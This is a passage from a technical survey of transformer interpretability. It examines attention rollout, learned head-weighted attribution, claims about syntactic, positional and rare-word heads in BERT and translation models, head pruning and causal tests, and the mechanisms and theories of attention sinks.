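Both causes of the problem do carry over to transformers. A head's output is also a weighted sum, so if its value vectors are nearly identical, very different attention patterns give nearly the same output. A large weight on a very short value vector also adds little, so researchers have introduced corrections based on the vectors' length. Transformers also mix information between positions, and they do so in every layer, so a late head that attends to "Mary" isn't necessarily retrieving the name.

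Transformers complicate this further because they have many heads per layer, and heads can work against each other. For example, name mover 9.9 and negative head 10.7 both attend to "Mary" but have opposite effects on the prediction.

To deal with the mixing, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces attention back through the layers to the input tokens. For each layer l, they average the attention weights over all heads to get a matrix Wₗ. They then add the identity matrix I, because the residual stream also carries each position's own content forward, and halve the sum so that each row still adds up to 1:

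Aₗ = ½ Wₗ + ½ I

The rollout Rₗ is the product of these matrices up to layer l:

Rₗ = Aₗ Rₗ₋₁, with R₁ = A₁

For example, a text might have two tokens, "key" and "cabinets", with the first attending only to itself. In layer 1, the attention weight from the second position to "key" is 0.8, which becomes 0.4 in A₁. In layer 2, that weight is only 0.2, which becomes 0.1 in A₂, where the second position's weight on itself is 0.9. But the second position's input to layer 2 already came partly from "key", so the rollout weight of "key" is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. From the raw weights of layer 2 alone, "key" would seem to matter much less.

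Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to a given position. It takes far more computation on long texts.

They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". To measure each token's importance, they replaced it with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The table shows the average rank correlation with these scores over 2,000 sentences.

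| | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Layer 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout does much better than the raw weights of the later layers. But the raw weights of the first layer, where little mixing has happened yet, do almost as well as rollout through all six layers. The benefit was also much smaller for DistilBERT, a compact pretrained transformer, on film reviews. In that test, the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

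Rollout is still an approximation because it uses only attention weights, not what the heads write or what the MLP layers do. It also averages over heads, so attention from head 9.9 counts the same as attention from head 10.7. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proposes an alternative that combines relevance scores for each head with gradients and removes negative contributions, so the map depends on which answer is being explained. Rollout is also biased towards the first tokens of a text in models like GPT-2, where a position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before using rollout.

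### Learning which heads to trust

Researchers still use rollout, and sometimes state limits on what it means. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to transformers that predict numbers, and specifies that "influence" refers to the rollout calculation, not to how the model's hidden states develop. A review, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), still lists the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation among active research questions.

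In another review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recommend forming hypotheses from attention maps and testing them with interventions. Wang and colleagues had used roughly this approach on the naming circuit.

Attention weights can also predict the results of interventions, provided that one knows which heads to rely on. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to find the parts of a prompt that influence a language model's answer, meaning those whose removal would make the answer less likely. Measuring this directly requires running the model again for each removal. They instead give each part s of the prompt the score

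score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

Here aₕ(s) is the total attention that head h gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and the sum covers all heads in all layers. The coefficient θₕ is the same for every prompt. The coefficients are learned by removing random parts of many training prompts and fitting the scores to the resulting changes in the answer's probability.

Suppose a model has two heads with learned coefficients of 2.0 and 0.1. The first head gives sentence A an attention weight of 0.30 and sentence B 0.05, while the second gives them 0.10 and 0.60. Averaging the two heads' weights would rank B first, with 0.325 against 0.20, but multiplying each head's weights by its coefficient and adding the results ranks A first, with 0.61 against 0.16.

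Real heads differ in this way too. When Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the distances of an American football player's field goals, head 4 of layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the text. Two other heads attended mostly to passages that seemed unrelated.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as methods that carry out many removals for each new prompt, with a fraction of the computation. It works even for models where a plain average over heads is quite inaccurate. Using the scores to delete unimportant parts of the context improved the models' answers on a question-answering benchmark. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using the attention of every head to predict what would happen if part of the picture were removed.

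This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about what influences an answer, but that information becomes reliable only after training on real removals. The scores are also added together, so they can't account for the overlap between two sentences that state the same fact. A large coefficient doesn't show what a head does, because a head that doesn't affect the answer could still get one if it tends to attend to the same sentences as heads that do.

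## Syntactic, positional and rare-word heads

In 2019, while some researchers argued about whether attention weights explain single predictions, others used the weights to name attention heads. If a head usually attended from objects to their verbs, for example, they called it a direct object head. Such a name can stand for three claims:

- Correlation: the head's attention usually lands on the right word.
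- Information: one can tell more about the grammatical relation from the head's attention than from word order alone.
- Use: the model relies on the head to handle the relation.

Many related words are adjacent, so a head that always attends to the next word can show a strong correlation without adding any information. A head can also add information that the model doesn't need because other components have it too.

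### Grammatical relations in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied BERT-base, a 144-head transformer trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. They ran it on Wall Street Journal sentences in which linguists had marked the grammatical relations. For each head and each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction. For each relation, they counted how often each head's predictions were right, in both directions, and reported the best head.

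The baseline predicts the word at a fixed offset from the current one. For direct objects, the best offset is two words to the left. This finds the verb in "signed the contract", but in "signed the new contract" it gives "the". A head that tracks objects should still attend from "contract" to "signed".

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019), Htut, Phang and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT-large, which has 384 heads. They added a BERT-large with random weights as a second baseline. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. The two studies used different texts and grammatical annotations, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

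| Relation | BERT-base study: best head | BERT-base study: fixed offset | BERT-large study: best head | BERT-large study: fixed offset | BERT-large study: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
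| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Noun before a noun, as in "contract law" | 70.4 | 70.2 | – | – | – |

The direct object and determiner heads do far better than word order alone would allow, which is evidence that their attention both correlates with these relations and carries information about them. Choosing the best of several hundred heads inflates the scores, but the best heads from the random model, which has just as many, did much worse. The subject head beats its baseline but is wrong about four times in ten. The gain is small for adjectives and adverbs, and it is less than one percentage point in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with longer training. The best head for nouns before nouns does no better than always guessing the next word.

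That head, which Clark and colleagues call 4-10, is also their best head for adjectives and for two kinds of auxiliary verb. In all four relations, the target word usually comes later in the sentence. Head 4-10 may have one broader function, such as attending to the noun or verb that a phrase leads up to, in which case four separate labels would misdescribe it.

No single head tracks grammar as a whole. Across all grammatical relations, the best head in BERT-base was right 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for always guessing the next word. Htut and colleagues built complete sentence trees from each head's attention, but these were only slightly better than trees that link every word to its neighbour. They conclude that attention weights may not reveal much of what BERT is known to have learned about syntax.

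Clark and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that BERT's heads together carry a lot of information about syntax, even though each one covers only a small part of it. They trained a small classifier to find the word that each word depends on, using the attention weights of all 144 heads and a standard set of word vectors. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 58% for a classifier that used the word vectors and the distances between words but no attention weights, and 30% for one that used attention from a BERT with mostly random weights.

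None of these experiments tests whether BERT uses the heads. Clark and colleagues say it is an important finding that a head learns a syntactic relation, even if the model doesn't always use that head for a later task.

### Three kinds of head in translation models

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) first asked which heads matter and then what they do. The study used transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. In these models, an encoder with 48 heads processes the English sentence, and a decoder produces the translation.

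To rank the encoder heads, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the logit of the predicted word and works backwards, dividing the score at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. In every layer, a few heads got much more of the score than the rest. Voita and colleagues looked at the attention maps of these heads and described three kinds:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same neighbouring position, either the previous or the next token, at least 90% of the time.
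- A syntactic head finds the right word for a relation with an accuracy at least 10% higher than a fixed offset.
- A rare-word head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

Most of the positional heads ranked high. Clark and colleagues found similar heads in BERT. Four put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average, and five do the same for the next token.

The syntactic heads resemble those in BERT. In an English-Russian model trained on data from the WMT translation benchmark, the best head found a verb's object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the fixed offset. For adjectives in a model trained on film subtitles, the best head scored 81% and the fixed offset scored 80%.

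The best head found a verb's subject 45% of the time in the model trained on WMT text and 77% of the time in the model trained on subtitles. Voita and colleagues suggest that this relation matters more for translating subtitles, because Russian verbs change form depending on the person of the subject. The subject is in the first or second person in 53% of cases in the subtitles, compared with about 9% in the WMT text. This explanation would link the head to something the model has to do, but they left the idea for later work.

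Each model has one rare-word head, which is in the first layer and ranks far above the other heads there. In the subtitle model, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences, excluding those made up entirely of very common words. Random guessing would succeed roughly one time in eight, since subtitle sentences average eight tokens. This is good evidence that the head's attention correlates with rarity, and the high ranking suggests that the model uses the head. But rare words are often the names and nouns that matter most to a translation, so the head may be picking out important words regardless of their frequency.

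### Pruning as a test of the labels

If the labelled heads do important work, a model should be able to lose the other heads more easily. To test this, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each encoder head i by a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1. They then continued training the encoder with the loss

L = L_translation + λ Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0))

Here L_translation is the ordinary translation loss, and P(gᵢ = 0) is the probability that gate i is closed. The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, so a larger λ removes more heads. They kept the decoder fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the removed heads.

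Removing 38 of the WMT model's 48 encoder heads lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15 points, from about 29.6. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Cutting the subtitle model to 4 heads lowered its score by 0.25 points. When that model had 17 heads left, they still covered every function the researchers had identified, and the researchers conclude that specialised heads are the last to be removed.

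This supports the claim that the model uses these kinds of attention, but it is weaker evidence about particular heads because the heads change during pruning. When few heads remained, some positional heads also began to track syntactic relations. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues more generally that after enough retraining, the surviving heads no longer correspond one to one with the originals, so findings about their importance and roles may not apply to the original heads.

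Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without retraining. In a larger English-French model, they set the output of each of the 96 encoder heads to zero, one at a time. Only 8 removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and 4 of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points, from 36.05. Most layers still worked with a single head, but reducing the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder to one head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points.

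The claim that most heads are unnecessary holds here only for removing one head, or thinning one layer, at a time. When Michel and colleagues pruned heads across the whole model, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance fell sharply. As with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, removing one head understates what a group of heads does. Voita and colleagues removed a much larger share than 20%, probably because their model could adapt and they pruned only the encoder. Michel and colleagues also didn't sort the heads by what they attend to, so their results are little evidence for or against any particular label.

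In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) did test labelled heads. They looked for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes. For example, in "He was becoming agitated", such a head attends from "agitated" to "he". They used 473 short sentences and excluded links between adjacent words. Two of BERT-base's 144 heads stood out, with average attention weights of about 0.2 on these links.

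Kovaleva and colleagues then disabled heads in versions of BERT trained further on seven language tasks, such as recognising paraphrases. They disabled a head by making it attend equally to every token. This suits a label based on attention, because it removes the head's selective attention while keeping the head active. Disabling either of the two heads didn't lower accuracy on any task, and they conclude that the trained models don't rely on this information. The result is evidence against the claim that the models use it on these tasks, but they disabled the two heads separately, so one could have made up for the other.

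Disabling some heads even improved performance. The best single-head gain ranged from 0.1 percentage points on one task to 1.2 on another, and disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy on a textual entailment task by 3.2 points. The gains of 1.2 and 3.2 points came from the two smallest datasets. Among 144 heads tested on a small dataset, some will probably look harmful by chance, so the evidence that particular heads do harm is weaker than the evidence that many are dispensable.

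Kovaleva and colleagues also searched for subject heads, but the candidates turned out to be heads that attend to adjacent tokens. In English, subjects and verbs are often so close together that attention maps can't be used to tell the two kinds of head apart. The researchers suggest studying languages with freer word order.

Positional heads have better evidence of use than most syntactic heads, partly because researchers can write their attention patterns as rules. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) replaced learned attention in a translation encoder with simple fixed patterns based on position. Translation quality stayed about the same, and improved when training data was scarce. However, the fixed patterns seemed to make it harder for the model to choose between meanings of a word. Positional attention is therefore enough for much of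 what an encoder does, though this doesn't show that every learned positional head is necessary.

### Causal tests of syntactic heads

Recent studies have intervened on syntactic heads directly, mostly in models that predict the next word. In the test closest to the original labels, Timkey and Linzen redirected four subject-verb heads in GPT-2 Small, which weakened the model's preference for the true subject but didn't reverse it. They conclude that a head's syntactic specialisation shouldn't be equated with a specialised syntactic computation, because the same information reaches the output by other routes. The evidence suggests that this model relies only partly on its subject heads.

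A single head can have a more definite role in a narrower task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes how Pythia 1B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Neurons process the subject, one head in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the position before the verb, and neurons there promote or suppress verb forms. If the head carries only number, "subject head" would be too broad a name. Removing what heads contribute by attending from the subject to itself reduced the model's preference for the correct verb form by only 1.5%.

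MLP layers may contribute more than attention to other syntactic tasks too. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) zeroed heads and MLP layers one by one while models transformed the structure of sentences. It attributes 65% of the total effect to MLP layers and 35% to attention. These shares are rough, given the problems with zero ablation and self-repair.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested three heads in Pythia 1B on sentences with a displaced word, as in "what did Mary buy", where "what" is the object of "buy". Amplifying the heads' output improved the model's grammatical judgements, or left them unchanged where they were already near the maximum. It helped with several types of displacement, although the researchers had used only one to analyse the heads. The heads also seemed to help with other kinds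 of sentence, so they may track sentence structure more generally. These results are good evidence that the model can use the heads' output, and a reason to widen the label.

Other researchers intervene on heads first and look at attention afterwards. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses activation patching to find heads that matter for verb agreement in several languages, then describes their attention. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) sorts the heads of a circuit into types such as "subject-anchor" heads, which attend strongly from verbs to subjects. Before anyone names a head, this order gives some evidence that the model uses it, but the name still comes from an attention map. The GPT-2 study also describes its analysis of head functions as inconclusive.

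None of these tests covers BERT's direct object and determiner heads, which beat their baselines by the widest margins. There is evidence that the attention of those heads correlates with the syntactic relations and carries information about them, but whether BERT uses that information remains open.

### The 2019 labels in recent papers

Researchers still use the original method. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) adapts it to models like GPT-2 and treats the word with the strongest attention link as a head's prediction.

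Papers that cite these results often omit the original qualifications. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) states that interpretability research "consistently finds" heads specialised for linguistic relations, but does not mention that some of them only slightly outperformed a word-order baseline. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the positional, syntactic and rare-word heads and says that most others can be removed with negligible loss, but omits that the model kept training while they were removed. It also cites Michel and colleagues as showing that a small fraction of heads accounts for most of a model's capability, although performance in that study fell sharply once 20% to 40% of heads had been removed.

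Voita and colleagues found that positional heads ranked high in importance and were among the last that pruning removed. Kadem and Zheng misreport this finding, writing that these heads were among the least important.

Other papers are more careful. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites the work on BERT's heads but warns against treating attention patterns as explanations. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, cites Clark and colleagues but calls the attribution of functions to individual heads incomplete.

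## Attention to the first token

BERT adds a special token at the start of every text and a separator at the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues ignored attention to these tokens when they scored BERT's heads on grammatical relations. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT's 12, more than half of all attention goes to the separator. In models such as GPT-2, a similar share goes to the first token of the text, whatever it is.

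Researchers have called this pattern a "no-op", "null attention" and an "attention sink". The first two names imply that the head does nothing, while the third only describes where the attention goes.

### From "no-op" to "null attention"

Most of the passages Clark and colleagues used were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total. More than 90% of the attention from the separators went to the two separators themselves. This was evidence against the explanation that a separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read, since its attention should then spread over the whole passage.

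In "What Does BERT Look At?" (2019), Clark et al. speculated that a head attends to the separator token when its usual function doesn't apply. They called this a no-op, a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. For example, their best head for direct objects attends mostly to the separator from words that aren't nouns. They also measured how sensitive BERT's loss is to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, small changes to that attention barely affect the loss, though a large change might still matter.

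In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that GPT-2 Small gives 57% of its attention to the first token on average, and some heads give it more than 97%. Heads seemed to attend there by default when no other token was relevant, so Vig and Belinkov called this null attention and excluded it from their analysis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium, where the first token gets 52% of all attention.

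### Dropping the first tokens

The name "attention sink" comes from an engineering problem. To generate text efficiently, a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and in a long conversation this cache outgrows the available memory. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that keeping only the most recent tokens, an obvious solution, fails as soon as the first tokens drop out of the cache.

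The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5 equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache. Keeping the first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 instead lowered it to 5.40. When the researchers replaced the first 4 tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, so the model needs tokens in the first positions, but it hardly matters which tokens they are.

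The damage varied a lot between models. In the table, the total size of the cache is the same across each row.

| Perplexity | No first tokens kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the softmax, which computes a token's attention weight as the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. If the first token's exponential is 90 and the others add up to 10, the other tokens share 10% of the attention. Removing the first token from the cache raises their share to 100%, so each one's weight becomes ten times as large, and the head adds far more to the residual stream than it did in training.

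"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" argues that because attention weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is useful to a head, the model learns to put the surplus somewhere harmless. The first tokens suit this purpose because every later position can attend to them. The paper's experiment, which drops these tokens from the cache, is good evidence that the models rely on their presence in the softmax. It can't show that the tokens contribute nothing, because dropping a token removes its value as well as its key.

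### Large weights on short vectors

In a head's weighted sum, a token with a weight of 0.95 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.095. A token with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.2, about twice as long. An attention map of this head would highlight the token that contributes less.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the whole contribution,

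‖Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head's value and output weights produce from the token at j. They applied this to BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages from the earlier BERT study. As in that study, the separator, the start token, full stops and commas had large attention weights, but their contributions were generally small.

The separator's attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so BERT tends to give the separator the most attention where its vector is shortest. The correlation was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for other tokens. This supports the no-op interpretation more directly than the earlier test, because it explains how a head can attend strongly to a token but add little to its output.

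BERT also seems to discount common words in this way. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and the length of its vector, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors. The correlation between rank and attention weight was 0.06, so researchers who looked only at the weights would have missed this pattern.

A vector's length is still an imperfect measure of its influence, because two long vectors can cancel each other and later layers may be sensitive to a short one.

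*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in Google's Gemma 7B. A head in the first layer attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. Of the tokens in the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start-of-text token has the shortest, so the head's output is large when the previous token is an apostrophe and very small when it isn't.

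### How GPT-2 builds a sink

A head needs a way to recognise the first position and give it a high score from everywhere in the text. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how GPT-2 Small does this:

1. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the residual stream identifies the first position from the start.
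2. The first MLP layer turns the vector for the first position into one with three extremely large entries, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Layers only add to the residual stream, so these entries persist.
3. In most later heads, the key weights at these three entries line up with a fixed part of the query, and the first token gets a high score.

The fixed part of the query is a learned bias b, which a head adds to the query at every position. Its effect on the score of position j is

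Δⱼ = b · (W_K xⱼ)

This doesn't depend on the position that the head attends from, so a large Δ for the first token raises its score from every position in the text. In a short text, a fairly modest advantage can give the first token most of the attention. If the first of 40 tokens scores 5 higher than the other 39, which all have equal scores, its attention weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 39), or 0.79. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same advantage would give a weight of only 0.13.

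To test the account, the researchers intervened on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. They measured the average attention weight from the second half of each input to the first position, across all heads in eight of the 12 layers.

| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
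| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Swap the two positions' signals as processed by the first MLP layer | 0.035 |
| Swap the two positions' signals in unprocessed form | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLP layers | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights at the three large entries | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights at three random entries | 0.563 |

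The clearest evidence comes from the two swaps, which both change the output of the first MLP layer. Only the swap of the processed signal removes the sink, so later layers must rely on the position information after the MLP layer has processed it. The first token's identity has little effect, which agrees with the line-break experiment.

The circuit is incomplete, since about 45% of the sink remains without the query biases and 65% without the three key entries. Half of the sink also remains when the model skips every MLP layer, but skipping them disrupts the model so much that the result is hard to interpret. Ran-Milo and colleagues say other components must also contribute.

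They also point out that sinks appear in models without query biases, in models without MLP layers and in models without position encoding. Different models must therefore build sinks differently. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a related way that sinks form in newer architectures. A few early MLP layers greatly amplify certain tokens, and the normalisation step before attention then turns these tokens into nearly the same vector in every prompt. Their keys are therefore almost constant, and a sink forms in any head whose queries match those keys better than other keys.

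Very large entries may not always appear before the sink. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) compared when the two appeared in 50 prompts given to Qwen3. The sink formed at layer 3 in 10 prompts and at layer 7 in the other 40, but the largest entry jumped suddenly at layer 6 in both groups. By their strict definition of a jump, the sink sometimes forms first. They also found a broader change in the hidden states that was clearest about two to three layers before a sink. Editing this property weakened later sinks slightly in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

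### Surplus attention and over-mixing

None of these mechanisms explains why training produces sinks. In the surplus-attention theory, heads need a way to add nothing, but the theory doesn't explain why adding nothing would be useful so often. Barbero and colleagues suggest that it prevents over-mixing. Attention blends information from different tokens, and repeated blending over many layers or a long text can make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. A head can skip the blending by attending to a first token with a short value vector.

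They support this with an upper limit on how strongly a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers:

‖∂xⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂xᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ Σ (ᾱ⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · ᾱ⁽¹⁾)

The sum covers every path from i to j through the layers. Each ᾱ is the total attention weight over all heads for one step of the path, plus a term for the residual connection, and C limits how much any layer can amplify a change. If a path has two attention steps of weight 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.2. If a sink takes 90% of the attention at both steps and the other weights shrink tenfold, the product falls to 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, a hundredth of what it was. The formula gives only an upper limit on the effect, and Barbero and colleagues derived it with the attention weights held fixed.

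To test the idea, researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. When they removed the start-of-text token from the prompt, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother.

Their own training runs suggest another explanation for this result. They trained models with about 120 million parameters, some of them with a start-of-text token always in first place. When they removed the token from one of these models, its sinks vanished, but its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token formed sinks on whichever token came first and had a normal loss of 2.70. If Gemma depends on its start-of-text token as the first model did, removing the token may break the model, and the extra spread would then be weak evidence about what sinks are for.

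The limit also implies that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. To count them, Barbero and colleagues used the sink rate, a measure from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024):

sink rate = (1 / LH) Σ 1[(1/T) Σᵢ Aᵢ₁ > ε]

The outer sum covers the H heads in each of the L layers. For each head, the inner expression averages the attention to the first token over all T positions, and the head counts as 1 if this average exceeds a threshold ε. If four heads have averages of 0.95, 0.85, 0.50 and 0.10, the sink rate is 50% at a threshold of 0.8 and 75% at a threshold of 0.3.

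| | Layers | Heads | Sink rate at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The introduction to the paper describes the last figure as almost 80% of the attention, but it is a share of heads.

The length of the training texts also had an effect. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed many, although all the models saw the same total number of tokens and reached similar losses. The over-mixing theory predicts both trends, but they don't rule out the simpler theory. A larger model may have more specialised heads, each with nothing to do on most tokens, and a longer text may contain more tokens that a given head should ignore.

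Graph transformers, which process networks such as the atoms in a molecule, are a difficult case for the over-mixing theory. Like language models, they risk blending their inputs too much, and attention over larger graphs makes this worse. Yet *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (2026) reports that the graph transformer GRIT rarely forms sinks on molecules and forms even fewer when trained on larger graphs. GRIT formed sinks far more often when given the dot-product attention that language models use. Over-mixing is therefore not enough to produce sinks, and the type of attention also matters.

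### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for one task, no solution without sinks is as good as one with them, so sinks in that task are not an accident of training. The input is a start token without content, followed by random vectors, one of which carries a trigger mark. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the vectors so far, excluding the start token, and everywhere else it must output zero. The task is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head does.

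At a position without the trigger, the attention weights still sum to 1. If a substantial part of that attention goes to the random vectors, the output can be close to zero for all inputs only if the head's value weights shrink those vectors to almost nothing. But the head uses the same value weights at the trigger, where it has to average the vectors. So at positions without the trigger, the head has to attend to the start token, whose value can be zero without affecting the average.

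For a model with one attention layer, the theorem shows that as the model's worst error approaches zero, the weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position without the trigger, with probability approaching 1. For models with several layers, the result guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at one such position.

Ran-Milo then replaced the softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of positions. These weights don't have to sum to 1, so a head can give every token a weight of zero. A one-layer ReLU model solves the task perfectly while giving the start token no attention at positions without the trigger. In experiments, softmax models trained on the task developed strong sinks and ReLU models developed none.

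The proof shows that the softmax can make a sink unavoidable, but it applies to models that consist only of attention layers. It also doesn't show how often a language model needs a head whose output is exactly zero.

### Language models without sinks

Changes to the architecture test these theories in models trained on real text. Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters. One was standard. The second used a modified softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator,

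Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

where sᵢⱼ is the score. This has the same effect as adding an imaginary token whose key and value are both zero, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1. The third model had an extra token with a learned embedding at the start of every training text. The table gives their perplexity when the cache keeps different numbers of first tokens. For the third model, the first token kept is the learned one.

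| Perplexity | None kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Imaginary zero token | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

Keeping only the learned token was enough, so it had completely taken over the role of the sink, though the model still needed a sink.

The result for the imaginary token is harder to reconcile with the surplus-attention theory. The model with this token could put its surplus attention there, yet it depended on the real first tokens even more than the standard model did. One possible reason is that the imaginary token always has a score of zero. A head can use it to switch off only by pushing the scores of all real tokens far below zero, whereas training can give a real first token whatever score is needed.

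*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* removed the sum-to-1 constraint. With sigmoid attention, which calculates each token's weight independently of the others, models with up to 1 billion parameters formed no sinks. This agrees with the ReLU result. The paper compares a sink to a bias in the keys that stores extra attention and need not contribute to the output.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) kept the softmax and added a gate after it. The gate multiplies each number in a head's output by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so the head can attend to ordinary tokens and still add almost nothing. The researchers trained models on 3.5 trillion tokens, including a standard 1.7-billion-parameter model, and found no sinks in the gated versions. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the gate cut attention to the first token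 from 46.7% to 4.8% and made training much more stable.

Gating is the most informative of these tests because the attention weights still sum to 1. That requirement therefore produces sinks only when heads have no better way to limit their output. The gated models are also evidence against the claim by Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts, if that claim covers every architecture. But a closed gate prevents mixing just as a sink does, so the result is compatible with the idea that heads need to avoid over-mixing.

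### Sinks that carry information

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of attention to a single token that look identical on an attention map. One is a no-op, in which the attention head adds almost nothing, and the other is a broadcast, in which many positions attend to the token to receive the same information from it.

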